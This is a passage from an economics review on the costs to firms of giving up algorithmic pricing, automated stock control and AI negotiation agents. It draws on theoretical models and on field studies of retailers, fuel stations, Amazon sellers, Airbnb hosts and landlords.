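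Slow retailers might charge more for reasons unrelated to software, such as delivery costs or loyal customers. Brown and MacKay tested the first explanation by comparing packs that differed only in the number of tablets, which let them separate the price per tablet from a fixed amount per pack. The fixed amounts varied too little between retailers to explain the price gap. Customer loyalty is harder to rule out. When Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data, they found that the two retailers with weekly pricing had more customers who would not consider another online shop, and a shop with such customers can charge more however often it changes its prices.

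In the fitted model, retailer A earns 22% more than it would if all five retailers set prices simultaneously, and the two weekly retailers earn about 4% more. So even the slowest retailers gain from the difference in speed, though far less than the fastest. Average prices are 5% higher than under simultaneous pricing, and the benefit that consumers get from their purchases is 4% lower.

These profits are simulated, and the market shares used in the simulation come mainly from Google searches. The comparison removes the speed differences between all the retailers at once, so it is closer to a collective withdrawal than to withdrawal by one firm. It does not give the profit that retailer A would make if it alone went back to weekly prices. The weekly retailers seem to have been running software on a slower schedule, and as far as the data show, they had not withdrawn from anything.

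### When the faster firm dictates the price

The slower firm did well in the first model partly because the faster firm only reacted to it. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), the faster firm can also commit to a pricing rule for many periods ahead. It picks a target price for itself and another for the slower firm. As long as the slower firm charges its target price, the faster firm keeps to its own. If the slower firm charges anything else, the faster firm's software immediately switches to the most profitable response to that price, usually a steep cut.

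The slow firm stays at its target price only if no other price would earn it more. Let α be the share of the period that remains after the fast firm reacts. The condition is that, for every other price the slow firm could choose,

profit at the target prices ≥ (1 − α) × profit before the reaction + α × profit after it.

If the fast firm reacts at once, α is 1 and the profit before the reaction drops out of the calculation. The fast firm can then choose the pair of target prices that earns it the most, as long as the slow firm earns at least as much as it could by disobeying.

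The paper's numerical example uses a different demand formula, in which each firm earns 0.75 under ordinary competition and 1 in a cartel. The fast firm sets target prices of 1.93 for itself and 2.15 for its rival, compared with a competitive price of 1. At these targets, the fast firm earns 1.21 and the slow firm earns 0.76. If the fast firm could not react, the slow firm could earn 1.29 by cutting its price to about 1.31. But the fast firm would immediately cut its own price to about 1.10, leaving the slow firm with 0.75. The slow firm can earn at most 0.76 by charging any other price, so the fast firm does not have to leave it more than that.

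Together the two firms earn 1.97, almost as much as a cartel and 0.47 more than under ordinary competition. Nearly all of the increase goes to the fast firm. The slow firm more than doubles its price but earns less than 2% more profit.

This outcome requires both speed and commitment. Once the slow firm charges 2.15, the fast firm could earn about 1.43 by cutting its own price to 1.38, and without a binding rule it would have reason to do so. Its threat is also less effective without the speed advantage. If the fast firm reacts with about 40% of the period left, the two firms earn the same, and if it reacts any later, the slow firm earns more. Firms do seem to have some speed and some ability to commit. Brown and MacKay point out that sellers of pricing software advertise both quick reactions and rules that a shop can set and forget, though a shop can presumably rewrite its rules when it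 sees a chance to earn more.

The slow firm's profit also depends on how harshly the fast firm responds to a price cut. If the fast firm immediately matches the cut, both firms end up at the cartel price and earn 1 each. If it instead threatens to sell at cost, Brown and MacKay find that it can push its rival's price above the cartel price. They do not give the slow firm's profit for this case, but their condition and demand formula imply that it falls to 0.33, less than half of what it earns under ordinary competition. The fast firm would earn nothing if it carried out the threat, so the threat works only if the rival believes that the fast firm cannot back out.

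Like the weekly retailers, the slow firm in this model never had a fast algorithm to give up, but the example still allows a rough estimate of the cost of withdrawing. A firm that can change its price as quickly as its committed rival earns 0.82. If it goes back to slow pricing and the rival can react at once, it earns 0.76, a loss of about 7%. Against a rival that threatens to sell at cost, it loses about 60%. Most firms with a reasonable margin can bear the first loss but might not be able to bear the second.

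A slow firm could be caught in this way without knowing it. In an extension of the model, the slow firm ignores its rival and finds its best price by trial and error, while the fast firm uses a smoother rule that lowers its price in proportion to the slow firm's. Each time the slow firm tries a lower price, it gains few sales, so it concludes that its customers don't care much about price and raises its price again. Having more competitors weakens the effect only slowly. With ten slower rivals, prices are still 18% above the competitive level. This is a working paper with theoretical examples, so it shows that this kind of coercion is possible but not how common it is.

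### Automating more than suits the firms

In both pricing models, at least one firm gains from the software. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, every firm can lose, because replacing workers reduces the spending on which all the firms depend. In an example based on the paper's illustrative proportions, seven firms each have 100 jobs that pay $100,000 a year. AI does each job for $30,000, saving $70,000. Workers spend half their pay on the seven firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay, so each lost job reduces the industry's sales by $35,000. Fitting AI into the business adds a cost that rises with each job replaced, from about $1,000 a year for the first to $100,000 for the last.

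The $35,000 loss is spread over all seven firms, so the firm that automates the job bears only $5,000 of it. It keeps automating as long as the cost of fitting in the AI is below $65,000, so it replaces 65 workers. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35,000 and stop at 35 workers. The firms are in the same position as the travel agents. A firm that stopped at 35 alone would give up $450,000 a year, but if all seven stopped there, each would be $450,000 a year better off.

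Competition makes this worse because it reduces each firm's share of the damage. A monopolist would bear the full $35,000 and automate 35 jobs. With two firms, each would automate 52 or 53, and with a very large number of firms, each would automate about 70.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they change the return on automating one more job. A basic income paid from general taxation gives people money to spend, but the amount doesn't depend on how many jobs a particular firm automates. A 20% tax on profits reduces both the saving and the costs by a fifth, so the 65th job still breaks even. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce the $35,000 loss, but they remove it only if the lost spending returns in full. If four of the seven firms agreed to automate less, each of the four would still automate 50 jobs, and the other three would stay at 65.

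A tax of $30,000 on each automated job makes a firm stop at 35 such jobs, because it charges the firm for the damage its automation does to the other six firms. But the firm then pays $1.05m a year in tax, which is more than the $450,000 it gains from everyone's restraint, so firms would benefit only if the government returned the money to them in a way that did not depend on how much they automated. The paper instead proposes spending it on displaced workers, which would also reduce the loss of demand and therefore the tax needed. A legal limit of 35 automated jobs per firm would restrict automation just as much in this example, but the paper does not consider one. Its conclusion that only a tax works therefore applies only to the six policies it compares.

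Several assumptions carry the result:

- **The lost spending does not come back.** In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, the problem would disappear, and if they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also accept that in an economy without frictions, interest rates would fall until other people's spending and investment filled the gap. They argue that this fails when rates are already near zero or when displaced workers cannot borrow.
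- **Firms cannot check on one another.** If each could verify how many jobs the others had automated, all seven could sign an enforceable contract and would not need a tax.
- **AI is not too cheap.** If the saving is so large that automating every job maximises joint profit, a tax has no excess to correct. The remaining problem is how to share the income.

The first assumption limits how far the model applies to decisions on prices and purchases. A supermarket chain that delegates its milk orders to AI may replace a few dozen buyers, whose spending hardly affects its sales. The loss of demand matters when firms replace a large part of the workforce.

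The $450,000 doesn't include any loss from losing customers, but an extension of the model adds one by letting AI produce more than the worker it replaces. If AI produces 20% more, a firm that stops at 35 jobs while the other six automate 65 each makes 107 units to their 113, and its share of the industry's sales falls from 14.3% to 13.6%. Better AI widens this gap and strengthens each firm's reason to automate. But when all the firms automate equally, none gains any share, because they split the same total spending equally. The tax therefore has to be higher to cancel the extra incentive.

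### Two quantities to measure

To find out whether a real firm is trapped, a researcher would first need to know how far its profit falls when it alone stops delegating. The researcher should compare the firm's profit with its own earlier profit, adjusted for anything else that changed. Comparing it with rivals' profits can mislead. In the first pricing model, the slower firm earned 28% less than its rival but more than it would have earned if both had been equally fast.

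The other quantity is the effect of rivals' delegation on the profit of a firm that decides by hand. The effect is negative for the travel agents, whose profit without software falls from $10m to $5m when a rival delegates, and positive for the pharmacies, whose profit without software rises from $10m to $11m. It also indicates whether firms would gain from stopping together. Comparing the profits of firms that never delegated, before and after their rivals adopted the software, would show the effect directly, provided that nothing else in the market changed.

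Prices are much easier to collect than profits, but a rise in the prices of firms without software doesn't show that they share in the gains. They do in the first pricing model, but in the coercion example the slow firm's price rises by 115% and its profit hardly changes.

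## Experiments comparing human and automated decisions in buying, stock control and negotiation

What a firm would lose by taking decisions back depends partly on how much better the software decides than its staff would. A retailer's ordinary records measure this poorly, because managers tend to step in on products where they expect the software to fail, and those products differ from the rest. Some retailers have avoided the problem by choosing at random where staff may overrule the software. Negotiation researchers have given stronger and weaker AI models the same bargaining task and compared the prices the models got.

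### Managers who can overrule the software

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants at a car parts retailer reduced profit by 5.77% when they overrode its software. The software identified parts that particular shops should stop selling, and the merchants, who manage the product range, could keep them. The experiment covered about 4,400 parts and 2,800 shops. For each part, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the shops and the merchants in the others.

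The merchants did better than the software on parts whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. The 5.77% applies to parts the software would have dropped, so it does not mean the retailer would lose 5.77% of its total profit if merchants decided everything.

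A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, compared fully automated stock decisions with decisions in which merchants could change the sales forecast the algorithm used. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average. The results may differ because these merchants changed only the algorithm's input, whereas those in the earlier experiment overruled its conclusion. The two experiments also concerned different decisions, so this may not be the whole explanation.

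For *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. Zalando's software sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers can override it, but only to cut the price further. In the first experiment, Zalando took the half of the managers' price cuts that were forecast to be least profitable and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. This raised prices on the affected products by 30%, reduced sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because there was little profit to begin with, as one half of the sample made a loss under the managers' prices.

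In the second experiment, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, Zalando blocked all overrides on a random part of the range. Where managers had wanted to cut the price, blocking them reduced revenue by 38% but had no statistically significant effect on profit on average. Blocking the half of these overrides that the forecast rated more highly did reduce profit, so these managers had information that the software lacked. Huelden and colleagues suggest that it was knowledge of fashion trends, which is hard to put into data.

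Neither experiment ran long enough to measure later discounts, because two weeks is a short time for a fashion retailer. A coat that does not sell at full price in October may need a much larger discount in January.

The managers at Zalando also chose where to step in, overriding about 7% of prices. An average product category contains about 39,000 products, so a manager who had to price all of them by hand could not give each one as much attention as the overridden prices get now. Managers already set the same discount in every country to keep the work manageable, while the software varies it. A firm that stopped using the software would have to set the other 93% of prices itself too. All three studies compare software alone with software that people can correct, so none measures what a firm would lose by giving up the software entirely.

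Li, Wang and Xu (2025) helped a convenience store chain introduce software that recommended when to reorder each product and how much to order. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* compares shops that received the software with shops that carried on without any system. In the shops with the software, service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. Sales and revenue did not fall, but the study does not report that they rose.

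A shop that gave up this system would therefore lose some of its manager's time and run out of products slightly more often. It might still be able to use the software's method, a basic moving average of past sales, which a manager could work out with a calculator. However, the managers in the comparison shops had never stopped ordering by hand, and someone who had relied on the software for ten years might do worse.

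Managers who often correct the software probably keep more of their ordering skill. In Li and colleagues' study, managers ordered popular items early when they expected demand to rise. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, an older study of five supermarkets, also found that managers consistently changed the orders their system suggested. Firms like these have delegated less than they appear to, and would find it easier to take ordering decisions back from the software.

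Customers of all these retailers could have gone to a rival, but shoppers change their habits slowly. Short experiments therefore probably miss most of the business a retailer would lose to rivals if it permanently gave up automated decisions.

### Contracts too small for a human buyer

In procurement, software can take on work that nobody did before. A large retailer has thousands of minor suppliers, such as those providing shelving or cleaning services, and a buyer's time may cost more than a better contract with one of them would save. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate such contracts with thousands of suppliers. The paper's source is Pactum's own website, which is reasonable evidence that the service exists but weak evidence of how much it saves.

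If a firm took these negotiations back, it might renew most of the contracts on the supplier's terms. It would then lose the agents' whole discount, rather than just the difference between their prices and those a skilled buyer would get. Suppose a grocer with a yearly profit of $2m spends $7.5m a year on small contracts, and its agents get prices 2% lower than it would otherwise pay. Giving up the agents would cost $150,000 a year, or 7.5% of its profit, before subtracting the vendor's fee it would save. The grocer could limit the loss by having people negotiate the largest contracts and renewing the others without negotiation.

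A company that reports savings from automated negotiation may be comparing new contracts with old ones. Prices might have fallen anyway, or a human buyer might have got the same discount. A better test would randomly assign similar suppliers to three groups. Automated agents would negotiate with the first group, human buyers would negotiate with the second, and the firm would renew the third group's contracts without negotiating.

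### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a marketplace at its San Francisco office in which agents based on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest.

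For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its user 12% or 13% on a typical deal. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. These figures come from a company's test of its own products with a small group of staff volunteers.

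The employees with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as employees with stronger agents rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had a different agent in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the Haiku agent's results. A firm that went back to a weaker agent or to human buyers could likewise overpay for years unless it learned what other firms were paying.

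Other experiments also find that stronger models get better prices. In simulated consumer purchases, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen model got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. Liang and Xu studied a situation closer to corporate purchasing, with nine models and 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The table shows the buyer's average percentage share of the total gain from the deal when the two sides used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the weaker GPT-5-mini.

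| | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 35.2 | 41.9 |

If both sides start with GPT-5.2 and the buyer switches to the weaker model, the buyer's share falls from 37.9% to 35.2%, a loss of about 7%. If the seller switches instead, the seller's share falls from 62.1% to 47.7%, a loss of about 23%. The seller's proportional loss was about three times the buyer's, although the models and the product were the same.

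The stronger model does not always win when the two sides use models from different vendors. Qwen3-Max, the largest Alibaba model in the study, kept only 27.3% of the gain when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. A firm losing money in negotiations may therefore be able to fix the problem by changing vendors.

The instructions affected the outcome even more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu set how quickly the deal lost value for each agent with each round of delay, and told both agents these rates. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% of the gain when the deal lost value more slowly for them, and about 26% when it lost value more slowly for the seller. Anthropic, by contrast, found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after accounting for the asking price. These findings do not necessarily conflict,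 since an aggressive tone does not change how much either side loses from delay.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the agents' advantage comes from skilful strategy. Agents that knew what the other side wanted took it into account early in their reasoning but did not reliably get better terms. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. In Liang and Xu's study, too, Google's model did well against other vendors' models after claiming 82% to 92% of the gain in its first offer. A human buyer could learn to open with a demanding offer, so a firm might recover some of the advantage without an agent.

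A firm can also do worse with a weak agent than with no agent. The least capable models in Liang and Xu's study accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, despite instructions not to. The strongest models never did so when they negotiated with copies of themselves. A simple program that calculated the expected profit before anyone signed would catch most of these mistakes, but Liang and Xu deliberately left out such checks and human approval.

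These price gaps are between two agents, so they only approximate the gap between an agent and a person. Some experiments do include people. In one by Chen and Huang (2026), described in Liang and Xu's review of earlier research, people acted as retailers and language models as their suppliers. The models reproduced many of the patterns seen when people bargain with each other, but they behaved stably only after being told the minimum profit to accept. This makes it risky to assume that a firm would lose as much by replacing its agent with an experienced buyer as by replacing it with a weaker agent.

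The money a firm loses in a bad negotiation goes to its supplier, not to a rival. The loss puts the firm at a competitive disadvantage only if rivals keep better AI agents and pay less for the same goods. If all the grocers in a region gave up their agents and the dairies kept theirs, the grocers would all pay more for milk and could probably pass some of the increase on to shoppers. A grocer that was the only one to give up its agent would find it harder to pass on the increase.

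Even a small gap could be serious for a firm with a thin margin. A grocer that earns $2m a year and buys $75m of goods would lose its entire profit if it paid 2.7% more for everything. But it is unlikely to face a gap on milk as large as the 12% Anthropic's employees faced on their second-hand goods, because milk has a market price and the grocer can ask another dairy for a quote. The buyer in Liang and Xu's study had no other supplier. No new suppliers could enter and no firm could go bankrupt, so the study cannot show whether the losing side would adapt or go out of business.

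### Sellers who choose their own pricing rules

Many sellers on online marketplaces use repricing tools, which change prices automatically according to rules the seller picks, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one cent. The seller still controls the strategy, but the tool's maker decides which options are easiest to choose.

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested how much this matters with 966 people recruited online, most of whom were presumably not professional sellers. Participants acted as sellers in fixed pairs, and each pair played five games of 50 periods. The two sellers offered the same product, which cost nothing to make, each at a whole-number price from 2 to 10. In each period, a single customer bought from the cheaper seller. Before each game, participants chose a starting price, a rule to follow after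 making a sale and another to follow after losing one. They could not change the rules until the game ended.

All participants could build the same rules, but some saw extra features. One was a warning that price wars destroy profit. Another was a button that filled in a complete rule, which started at the maximum price of 10 and then matched the rival's last price. Text beside the button explained that both sellers would earn more if both used it. The table shows the average price the customer paid. The last column shows the results of a simulation that paired each participant's first set of rules with those of people who had used the plain tool.

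| Features of the tool | Both sellers have the same features | Rival has the plain tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tool | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Chatbot that gives neutral advice | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Warning, and a chatbot that repeats it | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 3.53 |
| Warning, and the one-click rule | 5.28 | 3.86 |

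The one-click rule raised the price by 54%, even though many participants ignored it and built their own. About 40% of the rules in this group matched the rival's price after a lost sale and did not undercut it after a win, compared with 8% among users of the plain tool. The neutral chatbot had no significant effect, so the increase came from steering people toward certain rules, not from giving them better information about the game.

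Regulators often rely on human control to limit the harm that automated systems can do. In this experiment, people wrote every rule themselves, and Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that their freedom to choose allowed the tool's provider to influence prices. A retailer that switches off a fully automated pricing system and asks its staff to set rules in a vendor's tool has therefore only partly taken the decision back. The staff can choose any price, but they may keep choosing those the vendor's default settings favour.

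The retailer might be happy with that, because each seller earned about 2.64 per period with the one-click rule and 1.72 with the plain tool. If both sellers gave up the rule together, they would each earn 35% less, and customers would gain exactly what the sellers lost. The experiment does not show what a seller would lose if it gave up the rule while its rival kept it. When only one seller had the one-click option, the price was still 20% higher than between two sellers with the plain tool, but one cannot tell from the price which of them made the sales. The experiment also had no third seller who could undercut them both.

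Hillenbrand and colleagues then let language models choose the rules. Llama 3.3, an older model, set lower prices than people with the plain tool. GLM-5, a newer model, set the highest prices when it reasoned at length before answering. In a further 15 pairs, each seller used either GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with extended reasoning, and the average price was 5.20, about as high as with the one-click rule. People were easy to steer, but they competed harder than GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 with extended reasoning when the tool did not push them towards higher prices. If two sellers both went back from a reasoning model to people with a plain tool, they would probably charge less and earn less, even if their staff made no mistakes.

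## Automated pricing in fuel, online marketplaces and housing

In economic models, a firm that prices by hand can lose or gain when its rivals start using pricing software. Petrol stations, online sellers and landlords have competed in markets where only some firms automated. Most of the firms that priced by hand had never automated, so they provide only indirect evidence of what happens when a firm gives automation up. The closest case is a fuel retailer in Australia that gave up its automated feed of rivals' prices while the rivals kept theirs.

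### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, and websites, phone apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study pricing software that became widely available to the stations in 2017.

No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in how stations set prices. Two of them describe the method in a short article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The researchers measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to a rival's change, and how strongly its prices responded to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week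 in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. Because a single measure can change for many reasons, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017.

Comparing the profits of stations that adopted the software with those of other stations could mislead, because adopters may be better run or may be reacting to a change in local demand. Assad and colleagues therefore used only the part of a station's adoption that could be predicted from adoption at its brand's other stations. If many of those had adopted, headquarters had probably helped with training or money, which made adoption more likely at a given station for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Without this step, they found almost no effect on margins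 in their 2020 draft. The estimate could still mislead if the brands that supported the software changed something else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy.

Estimated this way, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its pump price and its wholesale cost and taxes, by roughly 15%. Margins rose only at stations with competitors in the area. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if all of the stations adopted, and then by almost 40%. These figures are from the version the journal accepted. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reported increases of 9% for the average station and 28% in two-station areas where both adopted, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, still cites the 28% figure.

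Better forecasting should also help a station with no rivals, so the lack of a gain there suggests that the software worked by weakening competition. However, the 2020 draft's estimate for these stations was imprecise and did not rule out a gain of up to about 15%. Once all the stations in an area had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. This also suggests weaker competition, because immediate matching discourages cuts. In the draft, most of the increase in margins came more than a year after both competing stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with it gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

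### What the German stations without software lost

If only one of two stations adopted pricing software, it could have gained at the other's expense even if the area's average margin stayed the same. Assad and colleagues checked this in the draft by following stations without software before and after their only rival adopted it. They found no statistically significant change in these stations' margins or prices. Margins rose by an estimated 0.2 cents a litre, plus or minus about 0.8 cents. The average margin was 8.3 cents, so a fall of more than about 7% is unlikely.

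So a station that kept pricing by hand beside a single automated rival probably did not have to cut its margin much. It may still have sold less fuel, but the data cover only prices, not sales. A station that keeps its margin at 8.3 cents while selling 10% fewer litres loses 10% of its gross profit.

The stations without software also missed a large gain. In a two-station area, both stations' margins would rise by almost 40% if the second station also adopted the software. But the second station had never had these higher margins, so by refusing it missed a possible gain rather than losing existing profit.

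The same figures give a rough idea of what withdrawal would cost, if leaving has the opposite effect to joining. Suppose both stations have adopted the software and earn 11.6 cents a litre, 40% more than before. Whether one or both go back to pricing by hand, both margins return to 8.3 cents, a fall of a little over a quarter. Judged by margins alone, withdrawing is therefore expensive but carries almost no competitive penalty. The owner would keep the software to protect high prices rather than to avoid losing business to the rival station.

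The study could not observe such a withdrawal because the draft counted a station as an adopter in every month after its behaviour changed. A station that bought the software in 2017 and cancelled it in 2018 would remain in the adopters' group. The finding on full adoption also comes from only about 100 of the draft's nearly 1,300 two-station areas, those that ended with two adopters. Another 390 had only one adopter throughout. Prices may also behave differently now that Germany has a noon rule for fuel prices, introduced in April 2026. Petrol margins have since risen by about six cents a litre, according to DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026).

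### An Australian retailer that lost sight of its rivals' prices

In 2014, Australia's competition regulator took action against Informed Sources, a data company, and the country's five major fuel retailers. The retailers sent the company the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes, and in return they could see everyone else's. Drivers could not see the data. The regulator alleged that the retailers were using the service to coordinate prices. Under the settlement, one of the five left the service, so it stopped sending its prices and could no longer see its rivals' prices quickly or in detail. Informed Sources then collected that retailer's prices by hand and passed them to the other four, who could still see the whole market.

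Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, compared the retailers before and after the change.

| | Retailer that left | Four retailers that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin, Australian cents per litre | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Change in market share | −33% | +45% on average |
| Change in daily profit | +4% | +38% to +77% |

The retailer that left began to change its prices less often and raised them more than anyone else. Its rivals could see that it was slow to react, so they had less reason to fear a price war and raised their own prices too. Many drivers moved to the cheaper rivals, and the retailer's sales fell by a third. But its margin rose by more than half, so it still earned slightly more than before.

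The retailer did badly in market share and in profit relative to its rivals, but its own profit was no lower than before. Brown and MacKay's model of pricing speed predicted this pattern. In the model, the slower firm charges more than its rival and gains less, but still gains. The German results do not fit the model, since stations without software showed no detectable rise in margin when their rival adopted it. One possible reason is that these stations had always priced by hand, so their rivals learned nothing new about them, whereas the other Australian retailers all knew that the one that left could no longer see their prices.

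The higher prices lasted for years, so the result does not depend on customers being slow to notice. However, Byrne and colleagues did not have the retailers' financial accounts, so they calculated profits from prices, costs and a model of where commuters buy fuel. In the version they published in 2025, they still find that competition weakened, though the figures may differ from those in the 2023 draft.

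The retailer also gave up less than it would have in a full withdrawal. It lost information but presumably still had the staff and systems that turned information into prices, so it did not have to rebuild a pricing department. It left because of a legal settlement, whereas a retailer that chose to leave might have been one that expected to do well.

The regulator had wanted to increase competition, but competition fell. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues warn in a later theoretical paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), that removing only one participant from a price-sharing service may not break up coordination. If all five had left, they might have competed harder and each earned less. In that case, the competitive penalty for the only one that left would be negative, like that of the pharmacies in the earlier example. Nobody observed the five without the service,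 so the size of the penalty is unknown.

### Sellers on Amazon

Amazon often lists many sellers of the same product on one page. It picks one to receive the order when a shopper presses the default purchase button, and a shopper who wants a different seller has to look for it. A seller that Amazon stops picking can therefore lose most of its sales of that product, even if its price is only slightly too high.

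In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Chen, Mislove and Wilson identified sellers that probably used pricing software by looking for prices that closely followed those of other sellers. These sellers won Amazon's buy button more often than the rest, even when they did not offer the lowest price. This is some evidence that sellers who priced by hand lost business to automated ones, which the fuel studies show less directly.

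The comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the software. Amazon also considers how reliably a seller delivers, and sellers that invest in pricing software are likely to be larger and better organised. Their wins without the lowest price also suggest that other factors mattered, since undercutting rivals by a cent would not explain those wins. A well-run seller that switched its software off would keep its delivery record and might still win the button often. To measure the loss, a researcher would need to follow the same sellers on the same products before and after they stopped using the software.

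The study is also ten years old, and pricing software has since become more common among online sellers. According to Byrne and colleagues, Chen and Tsai showed in 2023 that Amazon, which sells many products itself, uses its data on other sellers' sales to adjust its own prices quickly. Independent sellers lack that data, whether they price by hand or with software. A manual seller would therefore lose some business to Amazon even with pricing software, and that loss should not count as a cost of giving the software up.

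### Hosts on Airbnb

Airbnb has offered its hosts free software called Smart Pricing since 2015. A host can let it set the nightly price or switch it off at any time. Hanazawa (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform*, cites American data from 2015 to 2017 in which 2,118 hosts used it and 7,278 did not. The hosts who used it charged $179.80 on average, and the others charged $194.61.

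Most hosts declined the software, and they charged about 8% more than hosts who used it. At the higher price, a host can earn the same revenue from fewer booked nights, with less cleaning. But the two groups may have let different kinds of homes. Owners of plain, inexpensive flats have less reason to spend time on pricing and so more reason to accept the software. The price gap doesn't show whether hosts without the software lost bookings, or whether their earnings fell when their neighbours adopted it.

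Hanazawa's own data, from Tokyo in 2024, cannot settle this either. They do not show who used Smart Pricing, so Hanazawa assumed that a host used it if the listing was cheap and its price changed every day. About 17% of hosts met both conditions. Because a low price is part of the definition, a comparison with other hosts would show these hosts charging less whether or not Smart Pricing lowered their prices.

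The Tokyo study is more useful for judging whose profit the software maximises. Airbnb takes a percentage of every host's earnings, including hosts who set their own prices. Airbnb says that Smart Pricing maximises the revenue of the host who uses it. Hanazawa simulated a version designed to maximise Airbnb's total commission instead. The software would then raise its users' prices by up to half, because some of the guests they lost would book with other hosts and Airbnb would still earn commission. Airbnb's commission would rise by 38% on average. Hosts who had declined the software would gain from their neighbours' high prices, while a user could do better by giving it up. The case is hypothetical, but it shows that a platform's software may not give its users an advantage over hosts who do not use it.

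Hosts who price by hand spend time on it, a cost separate from any competitive penalty. Hanazawa cites an older study of business pricing that put the total cost of setting prices, including gathering information and making decisions, at 1.22% of revenue.

### Rented apartments

Many large American landlords use software, most prominently RealPage's, that recommends a rent for each apartment. In the best-known study of its effects, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) collected landlords' adoption decisions by hand and matched them with rents and occupancy in fifty metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) summarises the results. Landlords with the software adjusted rents more to market conditions and charged more than landlords without it. Rents would be about 4% higher in a market where every landlord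 had adopted the software than in one where none had. Landlords with the same software appeared to set rents more like firms maximising their joint profit than like competitors.

A higher rent does not necessarily mean a higher profit. If a landlord has 100 apartments, with 95 let at $2,000 a month, and a 4% rent increase reduces the number let to 91, the building brings in almost the same rent as before. A landlord next door who kept the rent at $2,000 might have gained some of the four lost tenants. Determining which landlord earned more would require comparing both rents and vacancies over several years, since a policy that raises income in a boom may leave apartments empty in a slump.

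If landlords with the software do hold rents above the competitive level, landlords without it should benefit, because tenants have fewer cheap alternatives. The 4% figure does not show this directly, because it compares a fully automated market with one that has no automation, and neither market has both kinds of landlord. Ranade also cites an estimate by the White House Council of Economic Advisers that the software cost renters an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8bn in total, but this does not show how landlords without the software fared. The evidence that the software raises rents is also mixed, since an analysis of RealPage's 2017 purchase of a competing product found no resulting rise in rents across the market.

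### Why some outsiders lose customers

Buyers can easily compare fuel prices, and they act on small differences. Byrne and colleagues cite estimates that a station loses between 10% and 30% of its sales if it raises its price by 1%. At a pump price of €1.36 a litre, a German station that charged half a cent too much could lose between 4% and 11% of its sales. The 2020 draft's estimates were not precise enough to detect a price gap that small, which is the main reason to be cautious about the finding that non-adopters kept their margins.

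Yet easy comparison hurts an outsider only if rivals use their software to charge less. In Germany, the software raised margins where every station used it and left them unchanged where one station in a small market did not. In Australia, the retailer that had lost its data chose to charge more than its rivals. It lost customers, but the higher margin made up for the lost sales. An Amazon seller who loses the button cannot make up for lost sales this way, because a high price earns nothing on sales that go to someone else.

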